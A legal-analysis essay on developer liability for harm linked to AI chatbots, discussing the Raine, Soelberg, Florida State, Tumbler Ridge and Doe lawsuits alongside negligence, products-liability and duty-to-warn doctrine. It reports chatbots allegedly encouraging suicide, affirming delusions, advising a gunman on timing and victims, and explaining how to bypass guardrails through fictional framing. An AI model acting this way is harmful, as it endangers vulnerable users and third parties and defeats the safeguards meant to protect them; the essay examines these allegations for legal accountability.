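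The complaint's most important allegation about guardrails is that OpenAI had already detected the danger. It alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If this is accurate, OpenAI had already built the difficult part of the guardrail, the detector, and lacked only an adequate response to what it detected.

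The Raines propose an alternative design that automatically ends conversations about self-harm and suicide. They argue that it was feasible because OpenAI used similar protection for copyrighted material. They also want the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, refuse questions about suicide methods in a way users cannot circumvent, and alert parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

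Automatically ending a conversation could restore some protection, since Moore and colleagues found that models discourage self-harm less often as conversations grow longer. But someone who confides only in the model may feel abandoned when it suddenly stops replying, and most people a detector flags are not in danger. A jury applying the risk-utility test would have to count those harms. The Raines would have a stronger alternative design if they proposed refusing information about methods of self-harm and passing the conversation to a more cautious model, which would keep most of the benefit. Parental alerts are harder to assess because they could save one child and expose another to an abusive parent.

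In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It cited its testing and ChatGPT's many referrals to crisis services, and said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had misused it by evading its protections. The repeated referrals are good evidence that a guardrail existed but weaker evidence that it was adequate, since a developer has reason to try something else when the same message has failed dozens of times to change anything.

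On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) made the case part of a proceeding that brings together 12 lawsuits from several California courts. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, which delayed any decision on whether ChatGPT is a product.

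The lawyers who asked for coordination allege defects beyond missing guardrails. Their memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court lists persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, excessive agreement, constant encouragement to continue and availability at all hours. Some of these are easier to call defects than others. Agreeing with a user's delusion adds little to a product. Memory can deepen dependence, but it can also help a model detect that someone's messages have become darker over several weeks. Round-the-clock availability may be most valuable to a distressed person at four in the morning, if the chatbot responds safely.

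Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026 and that the defendants also include Microsoft. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits in the same court. One came from the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died that April.

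By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, National Law Review notes. As of 6 December 2026, Schulman does not appear to have ruled on that question or on whether ChatGPT is defective. OpenAI failed to stop a separate federal lawsuit over a murder and suicide, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports, but letting a case continue does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

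### Evidence that a developer was careless

If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines will have to rely on negligence and prove that OpenAI did less than a reasonable developer would have done. Courts usually start by looking at what other companies in the industry do.

Judge Learned Hand set the limits of that evidence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios then, although a set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry can fall behind, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

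Following industry custom gives a developer some evidence of care but no immunity. This matters for hosted models because so few companies make the leading ones. If five developers all decided that parental alerts were too much trouble, leaving them out would become customary. Falling below custom is more damaging, since the developer then has to explain why a measure its competitors adopted was unreasonable for it.

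Tests of rival models can provide similar evidence. For example, Aquilina and colleagues found large differences in how often models confirm delusions, which shows that a low rate is achievable. But to use such results against a particular developer, a plaintiff would need to show that a comparable model achieved a low rate before the injury, at a cost the developer could have borne.

A developer may also already use the missing guardrail elsewhere in its own products. The Raines' comparison with copyright is good evidence that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse an entire category of request. It is weaker evidence that refusal was the right response, because turning away a suicidal person may cost them a chance of help, while refusing to provide song lyrics does little harm. Anthropic's paired models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, offer a cleaner comparison, since anyone harmed through the less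 restricted version could point to a working alternative that the company was already selling. Anthropic would answer that it gives the less restricted version only to users it has approved.

A company's written safety rules are often the best evidence of what it considered reasonable. The Raines' amended complaint, filed in October 2025, alleges that OpenAI's rules once required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. It also alleges that the company instructed the model in May 2024 not to end such conversations and removed suicide from its list of prohibited content in February 2025. If the family can prove this, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody had thought of a stricter design. The company might still defend the change, since flat refusals can drive distressed people away, but it would need records showing that this was its reason.

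American courts generally let jurors consider a company's breach of its own policy without treating the breach as automatic proof of negligence. If a breach were automatic proof, a company could protect itself by promising less, as it already can under SB 53. A developer whose policy goes beyond ordinary care should not be worse off than one with no policy.

### Strict liability, products liability or negligence

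Collecting this evidence is expensive, and much of it is on the developer's computers. That is one reason some scholars would not require plaintiffs to prove carelessness. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives.

His main argument is that negligence cases focus on individual precautions. Lawyers argue about whether a developer should have added a filter, and rarely about whether it should have released the model. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer can take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on other people. Strict liability makes the developer account for that remaining risk when deciding whether to release the model.

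The existing rule is a poor fit for ordinary chatbots. The Restatement limits it to activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. Harm from deliberate misuse does not show such a risk, because the misuser is not taking reasonable care. Chatbots also seem to be in common use, since the plaintiffs' memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court cites more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. Weil could reply that only a few companies train such models, but the Restatement's comments treat electricity transmission as common although few companies do it. His proposal is more plausible for a model that could design a pathogen, where the risk is greater and unrestricted access need not be common.

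Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it better accounts for what he calls externalised benefits, which reach people who pay the developer nothing. A medical model may help a researcher whose discovery saves thousands of patients, yet the developer earns only a subscription fee. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its model causes, but collects only a small part of the benefit, may withhold a model that would benefit society. In this invented example, two developers have each taken reasonable care, and each model still causes $60 million of harm.

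| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before damages | $40 million | $40 million |
| Benefit to everyone else | $100 million | $10 million |
| Remaining harm | $60 million | $60 million |
| Net benefit to society | $80 million | −$10 million |
| Developer's result under strict liability | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Developer's result under negligence | $40 million | $40 million |

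Society is better off with model A and without model B, but strict liability would keep both off the market and negligence would allow both. A court applying negligence could find that no reasonable developer would have released model B, but Weil doubts that courts would go that far. Under strict liability, he would subsidize models like A, which would require the government to estimate benefits that are hard to measure. The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore depends largely on which kind of model is more common. For general-purpose chatbots, which have an enormous number of harmless uses, Ramakrishnan has the better argument, but it weakens as the possible harm grows.

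Sharkey takes a position between these two. Products liability still weighs a design's risks against its benefits, but it focuses on the product, so plaintiffs don't have to reconstruct the developer's often hidden practices. She also argues that it brings out information. Drug companies, for example, must monitor a medicine after it goes on sale and revise the label when new dangers emerge, and lawsuits give them a reason to do so. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that tested its model before launch couldn't then ignore what users encountered.

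Ramakrishnan worries instead that liability discourages testing, and the medical comparison partly supports him. Drug companies can't remain ignorant, because regulators demand clinical trials before a medicine goes on sale. But Sharkey also wants both close scrutiny before release and lawsuits afterwards. She presents products liability as useful while regulation is missing, so she and Ramakrishnan disagree more about how well liability would work on its own than about the final arrangement.

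She also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of turbines that needed asbestos parts made by other companies could be liable for failing to warn about the asbestos. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to add guardrails once it learns that users are retraining its product to make sexual images of children. The comparison is imperfect because the court was applying maritime law to equipment that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator works without abusive retraining. A developer's knowledge of the abuse supports a duty more strongly than the turbine case does.

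Ramakrishnan objects to products liability partly because it may not cover some of what a developer does, such as storing its weights, using a model inside the company or giving selected customers private access. If a thief stole the weights from a badly protected server, the developer would have been careless about security, regardless of the product's quality. Negligence, by contrast, covers conduct of every kind. He also thinks that products liability focuses too much on consumers' interests, although many of the people a model could hurt never use it.

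Ramakrishnan accepts that a serious weakness of negligence is that a plaintiff may know exactly what a model did but not which careless decision led to it. Products liability already lets a jury infer a defect from a malfunction, such as a new car's steering failing on an ordinary drive, without an expert finding the broken part. He would bring a similar rule into negligence. The plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves much as a person committing an intentional tort or a crime would, or when it clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect.

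This rule could plausibly apply to the reply to Shamblin, because California makes it a crime to deliberately encourage someone's suicide. His parents would not have to show which stage of training produced the reply. The rule would not help someone harmed by an accurate answer about the height of a bridge, because that answer is not a malfunction. That plaintiff would still need to prove that a reasonable developer would have added a guardrail.

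The malfunction rule could in effect bring back strict liability. Even a careful developer will have rare failures, and if a model with 700 million weekly users badly failed one in ten million of them each week, 70 people a week would have a case. Jurors who saw only the terrible conversation might assume that somebody had been careless. The developer should therefore be able to respond with evidence of its testing, its failure rate and the guardrails it tried. Ramakrishnan's proposal would allow this, since the rule only gets the plaintiff's case to a jury. Allowing this evidence would also give developers a reason to keep the records that he worries they will avoid creating.

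Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to purely financial or emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. If an agent stole someone's savings, the victim could then sue the agent's developer even though nobody was physically injured.

### Europe, England and a bill in Congress

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American judges are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law, and the older rules will continue to govern products already on sale. On 6 December it was three days from applying.

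A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. Claimants need not prove carelessness. They can seek compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and personal data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the pensioner who loses her savings would get no compensation under it.

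The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction causes damage during reasonably foreseeable use. This is close to Ramakrishnan's rule, though here the developer has to disprove the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. Developers also remain responsible for updates within their control, so a company that hosts a model can't escape liability by arguing that the problem appeared only after launch.

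One difficulty from *Garcia* remains under the new directive, whose introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's highest court decided that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a chatbot's medical advice is the same kind of information, but the argument is weaker because the software itself produces the advice, while a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote. No court has yet applied the new directive to that distinction.

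English law relies more on negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own qualifies. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on new technology, issued a draft statement on liability for harm caused by AI. In the taskforce's view, an AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personality, but courts can apply ordinary negligence principles to the people and companies responsible. Judges may find the statement persuasive, but it cannot give English claimants the EU's presumptions, so a family like the Raines would probably find it harder to prove its case in England than in France.

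The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring American law closer to the EU's. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. OpenAI could then no longer avoid products liability by calling ChatGPT a service. Plaintiffs would still have to show what was wrong with the design, so disputes over alternative designs, such as ending conversations or alerting parents, would continue. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

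## Liability when a user commits the harm

A careless developer can still argue that somebody else caused the harm. If a user shoots someone or takes their own life, the user's decision comes between the missing guardrail and the death. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening act, and it sometimes relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

### Crime and suicide as intervening acts

Judges once tended to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between a defendant's earlier carelessness and the injury. Most now consider whether the crime was something the defendant was supposed to guard against. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because the purpose of locking the door was to keep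 thieves out.

The Restatement's rule on the scope of liability leads to the same result, because an intruder who uses an exploit written by a model does what the missing filter was meant to prevent.

This rule helps only a plaintiff who can show that the defendant owed a duty. American law generally does not require people to protect one stranger from another. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the Supreme Court of California confirmed that a duty can arise if the defendant helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The defendant in the same court's *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) had helped create the danger. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The station was liable because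 its contest had encouraged the race.

A developer whose chatbot urges a user on is in much the same position as the radio station. A developer that only has a record of the user's plan is closer to a bystander, so the victim would probably have to prove a special relationship. Many of the complaints against OpenAI make both claims, and the second is usually harder to win.

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, except when the defendant caused the mental illness that led to it or was a hospital or jail with the person in its care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man who killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent his suicide. A developer could compare its chatbot to those pastors, but the comparison is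 weaker if the chatbot supplied a method or discouraged the user from talking to his family.

In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in custody. England's highest court held that the police could not avoid liability by pointing to his decision, because they had a duty to guard against it. California's SB 243 might support a similar argument about companion chatbots, because an operator that never adopted the required crisis protocol would struggle to avoid liability by pointing to a user's decision to die by suicide.

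### Knowing that some customers are criminals

The Restatement cautions against inferring carelessness merely because a crime was foreseeable. A car dealer can be sure that some buyers will drive drunk, and a gun shop can be sure that some will commit robberies, but neither is careless just for making an ordinary sale. Likewise, a developer is not careless just because it knows that some of its millions of users are fraudsters. That knowledge gives it a reason to look for sensible precautions, but a user's fraud alone does not prove that the developer failed to take them.

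Some plaintiffs accuse the developer of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else do wrong. The US Supreme Court set strict limits on such claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal terrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong to be liable, and that the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, with no particular connection to the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's suit against gun makers that allegedly knew some dealers were supplying traffickers.

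A chatbot does more for an attacker than Twitter did, because it writes an answer to his question, but the company is still liable only if it had the necessary state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called his plan wise and assured him he could do it. Police later arrested him in royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook argues that a person who had said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law can treat even a few words as encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime, and the law does not recognise intention in software, so prosecutors would need to prove that someone at the company had that intention.

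*Taamneh* is a serious obstacle to allegations like the Florida Attorney General's that OpenAI's conduct "aided and abetted" mass shooters. It is less of an obstacle to negligence claims, which do not require that the company wanted to help anyone. The court's reluctance to make companies police all their customers could still influence a judge deciding whether to recognise a new duty.

### Whether the guardrail would have prevented the harm

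A plaintiff normally has to prove that the developer's carelessness was a but-for cause of the injury. For a missing guardrail, this involves two questions: whether it would have worked, and whether the user would have acted anyway. They combine as follows:

Chance of preventing the harm = chance of blocking the help × chance that blocking it prevents the harm

Suppose jurors think a filter would have had a 70% chance of stopping the model from helping, and that the user would have had a 60% chance of giving up without that help. Each outcome seems more likely than not, but the filter would have had only a 42% chance of preventing the harm. With no other evidence, the plaintiff should lose, but jurors who considered each question separately might wrongly find for her.

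Replaying the conversation with the filter switched on can help show whether it would have blocked the model's response. Evidence of whether the user would have committed the harm anyway may consist of his earlier plans, what else he read, and how he reacted when the model refused. He can't always be questioned, because sometimes he has died.

In the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI bases its causation defence partly on what Adam Raine told ChatGPT about his earlier suicidal thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). This history is relevant, but most people who have suicidal thoughts do not kill themselves. His parents could accept everything OpenAI says about it and still argue that he would not have killed himself without ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT suggested he seek help more than 100 times. That suggests another referral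 would have failed, but not that refusing to give him information about methods would have.

California courts phrase the test differently, asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for this test. The developer's conduct need not be the only or main cause, but it normally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. According to Krook, the judge in Chail's case found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. That finding would help a plaintiff in California, though it doesn't establish whether Chail would have gone to the palace without that encouragement.

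When two causes were each enough to produce a harm, courts relax the but-for test and can treat both as causes. Otherwise, if an intruder attacked a hospital using identical exploits from two chatbots, each developer could say that the other's exploit would have sufficed, and the hospital would recover nothing from either. The case is harder if the intruder used only one chatbot but could easily have used the other. The developer's carelessness may have made no practical difference, but excusing it for that reason would reward developers for being careless whenever their competitors were careless too.

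### Users who bypass a guardrail

Most of the law on people who defeat safety features comes from cases about factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because it did not have to design a guard that nobody could get around. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a jury consider a claim about a forklift whose overhead guard was easy to remove. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it added that a manufacturer may have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard, even if it is not liable for the design.

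These cases suggest that a deliberate bypass should not automatically excuse a developer. However, they do not address the control a developer keeps over a hosted model. The manufacturer no longer controlled the moulding machine when somebody cut it, whereas a developer runs the model during every jailbreak and can correct the weakness afterwards.

How easily the user bypassed the guardrail should therefore matter a great deal. A guardrail that anyone can bypass in ten minutes with a published trick may be little better than none. If the bypass takes an expert seven hours and a new method, the developer may well have taken reasonable care, and the victim's claim would fail before the court considered intervening acts. A jailbreak that was hard to discover can also become easy to use once someone publishes it.

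Fictional framing is a good test case because developers have known about it for years. OpenAI says Adam Raine evaded ChatGPT's protections. If he did so by saying he was writing a story, a reasonable developer should plan for that kind of bypass, although a model cannot refuse everyone who is writing fiction. The developer's position is worse if its model explains the bypass to the user. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told a future school shooter how to get around its guardrails by presenting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. If this is true, OpenAI could hardly blame the bypass entirely on her.

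Krook proposes making it a crime for users to knowingly bypass guardrails in order to commit an offence. Such a law could deter some people, but it would not determine whether the developer is also liable. A pensioner who loses her savings to fraud did not bypass any guardrails, and the fraudster's guilt is a poor reason to deny her a claim against a company that made the fraud easier.

### Soelberg: a user's delusions, his mother's killing and his suicide

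Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The two lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. Soelberg had talked to GPT-4o for hundreds of hours over several months. Lawsuits allege that it agreed with his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him, and eventually convinced him that his mother was one of them.

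Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025. Later that month, the estate of Soelberg, who killed her, filed a federal case claiming that he was also a victim of the product. The state case concerns Adams's death, and the federal case concerns Soelberg's (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because it was so similar to the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death, but said the answer might differ for each, because a design could encourage self-harm without encouraging violence against others. The failure-to-warn claims depend on which risks OpenAI knew about, and Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as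 saying that this "may not be the same risk" for mother and son.

That distinction also matters for the intervening-act argument. Evidence that OpenAI knew its model could deepen delusions helps both estates. But if its warnings and test results mostly concerned users who hurt themselves, Adams's estate would need more evidence that violence against a relative was among the risks that made the design careless. Although many people with delusions never hurt anyone, a chatbot that agrees that a named person is trying to kill the user makes the danger to that person fairly easy to predict.

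The reported claims rest mainly on what OpenAI knew about the model in general. They include no allegation that anyone at the company had read Soelberg's conversations, so they concern design more than a failure to warn Adams herself.

### Florida State: a plan in the chat log

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in a Florida federal court in May 2026. Prosecutors said ChatGPT advised Ikner on weapons and on where and when he would find the most potential victims (Fortune, 2026). Joshi's complaint, *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, includes claims of negligence, defective design and negligent entrustment. She also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Ikner's beliefs, told him how to operate guns, and failed to send the exchanges to a human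 reviewer (News4JAX, 2026).

OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were available from public sources. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, which Joshi disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by 6 December 2026.

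OpenAI's first argument depends on what it means for a company to know something. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's servers held questions that together described an attack before it happened. But if no employee had read them, OpenAI knew of the plan only in the sense that a phone company knows what its customers say. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to their employers, but it is unsettled whether they should also treat a company as knowing what is in text its software has processed. Joshi may not need to win this point, because she can argue that a reasonable developer would have had a filter or review system that recognised the pattern.

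The claim that the answers were public is about causation. Someone can look up how to operate a gun, so refusing to answer that question might have changed nothing. Advice on the busiest time and place is a bigger problem for OpenAI, even if the facts behind it were public. Without the advice, Ikner might still have attacked, but at another hour with fewer people around. Joshi has to prove that her husband would have lived, which is easier than proving that there would have been no shooting. She would then need to connect his death to the danger the advice added, since a change of timing alone could be a coincidence.

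A survivor has filed a separate federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). CyberScoop reports that Florida's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation in April 2026. A prosecution would require stronger proof of what people at OpenAI knew or intended than Joshi's negligence claim does.

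### Tumbler Ridge: a banned account and no call to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened a second one and kept using the service.

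Victims, their families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI in California. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused. Its complaint states that a single call "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but an apology is not an admission that the law required it to do so.

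Witnesses of the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits around the start of September, and British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI's departure from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI argued in its motions that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses are. The company said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). This suggests OpenAI may also dispute causation, since each of those institutions might have had a chance to intervene. The province replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

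On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that most of the shooter's chat logs must become public on 8 December. She allowed narrow redactions, including for advice about weapons and explosives. Her order concerns access to evidence, and as of 6 December no court had ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent. But Corley wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The plaintiffs can therefore argue about the chatbot's responses as well as the company's silence.

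OpenAI would find it much harder to claim ignorance here than in Florida, because its employees had reviewed the account and thought it dangerous enough to ban. Causation may be the plaintiffs' bigger problem, because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If there was a 70% chance that the police would have acted on a report, and a 70% chance that their action would still have protected the school in February, the chance of preventing the attack was 49%, just short of what the plaintiffs need. These figures are invented, and real evidence about what the RCMP would have done could easily raise or lower the estimate. The second account gives the plaintiffs another argument, because OpenAI would have had later opportunities to intervene if it could have connected that account to the first.

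### *Doe v. OpenAI*: a victim asks for help

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman in San Francisco alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to stalk her. He was a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had cured sleep apnoea. The chatbot allegedly told him that powerful forces were watching him and wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports about Doe, one of which gave her an integrity score of 26% and him 96%. He sent the reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

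OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld its decision the same day. The next day it apologised and restored the account. According to the complaint, he then emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports, which named Doe in full. She wrote to the company on 13 November, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. His threats grew worse over the following weeks. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

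OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary protection for Doe, and Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for what had already happened. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with its alleged reply in November, unless the company meant something narrower by "the situation", such as the man's imminent release from custody.

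Doe did not have the logs when she sued, so her complaint relies on what the user sent her. She alleges that his account contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion" when an employee reviewed and restored it. She knows of that title from a screenshot he sent about four weeks after the restoration, so the employee may never have had the chance to see the conversation.

The November letter is better evidence than the August flag, which concerned weapons and might have been a false alarm. In the letter, Doe told OpenAI who was in danger, who was responsible and how he was using ChatGPT. But the harassment had begun months earlier, so OpenAI's failure to respond could have caused only what came later. Blocking the account would also have prevented only some of his conduct. He used ChatGPT to disguise one threat in a simple code, but many free websites can do that, and he apparently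 left his threatening voicemails without any help. The long reports are the harm that depended most on the model.

### Negligent entrustment

Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment. Someone who supplies a thing to another person can be liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the person is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The usual example is a man who lends his car to a drunk friend. The friend's bad driving does not excuse the lender, because the risk of it is what made lending the car negligent.

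*Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) shows how a warning can affect a seller's liability. A Missouri mother telephoned a gun shop and begged it not to sell her mentally ill daughter a gun. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and she killed her father with it. Missouri's supreme court let the mother's entrustment claim proceed. Doe's letter to OpenAI resembles that call, but OpenAI had more control than the shop. The shop could not take the gun back after the sale, whereas a host supplies its model again every time the user logs in and can stop at any moment.

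The doctrine still fits hosted models imperfectly. It developed around physical objects, so OpenAI can argue that it does not cover access to a service. It also concerns physical harm, while Doe's main injuries are distress and damage to her reputation. And a drunk driver is dangerous whatever he plans to do with the car, whereas a troubled user who asks a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to harm anyone with it. A court could avoid the first problem by treating the decision to restore the account as ordinary negligence. It would still have to decide what the company knew about this user and whether he was likely to hurt someone with the model's help.

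Joshi's entrustment claim is weaker than Doe's on the reported facts. If OpenAI had not reviewed Ikner's chats, it had no particular reason to distrust him. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have a different problem, because OpenAI banned the first account. Their best entrustment argument would be that OpenAI let the banned user return.

### The duty to warn

The best-known exception to the rule that people have no duty to police strangers is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he meant to kill an unnamed but easily identifiable woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody told the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who decides, or should decide by professional standards, that a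 patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

Courts and legislatures soon narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did. The Supreme Court of California found no duty to warn because he had not said which child. Under a state statute, therapists can now be liable for failing to warn only when the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. English courts have been more cautious still. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a hospital whose former patient had killed a child, largely because nobody could have identified her in advance.

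If a court applied *Tarasoff* to hosts, the outcome of the Tumbler Ridge cases would depend partly on what the shooter wrote. A threat against her school might identify a group of potential victims specifically enough to create a duty, but general talk of violence would look more like *Thompson*. The logs due on 8 December may help show what she wrote. A court in British Columbia would be free to disregard *Tarasoff*, so the dispute over where to try the cases could affect their outcome.

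Doe would gain little from a warning, because she already knew that the user was stalking her and had told OpenAI so. She needed the company to investigate and close his account. A duty to warn would be more useful to anyone else he had named in his chats who was unaware of the danger.

### Whether a host should have these duties

The case for extending *Tarasoff* is easy to make when an employee has already read the messages. The employee may be the only person besides the user who knows of the threat, and making a call is a very small burden compared with the loss of a life. People also confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists. It would be odd to require a psychologist to act on a threat but let a company do nothing after it had read the same words, judged them dangerous and closed the account.

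A therapist has professional training and can ask the patient what he meant, but a company's reviewer usually sees a stranger's text, which might be part of a novel or a cruel joke, and has minutes to decide. Because dangerous users are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless people. If a company faced damages for every threat it failed to report and none for reporting someone wrongly, it would report far too many harmless users to the police.

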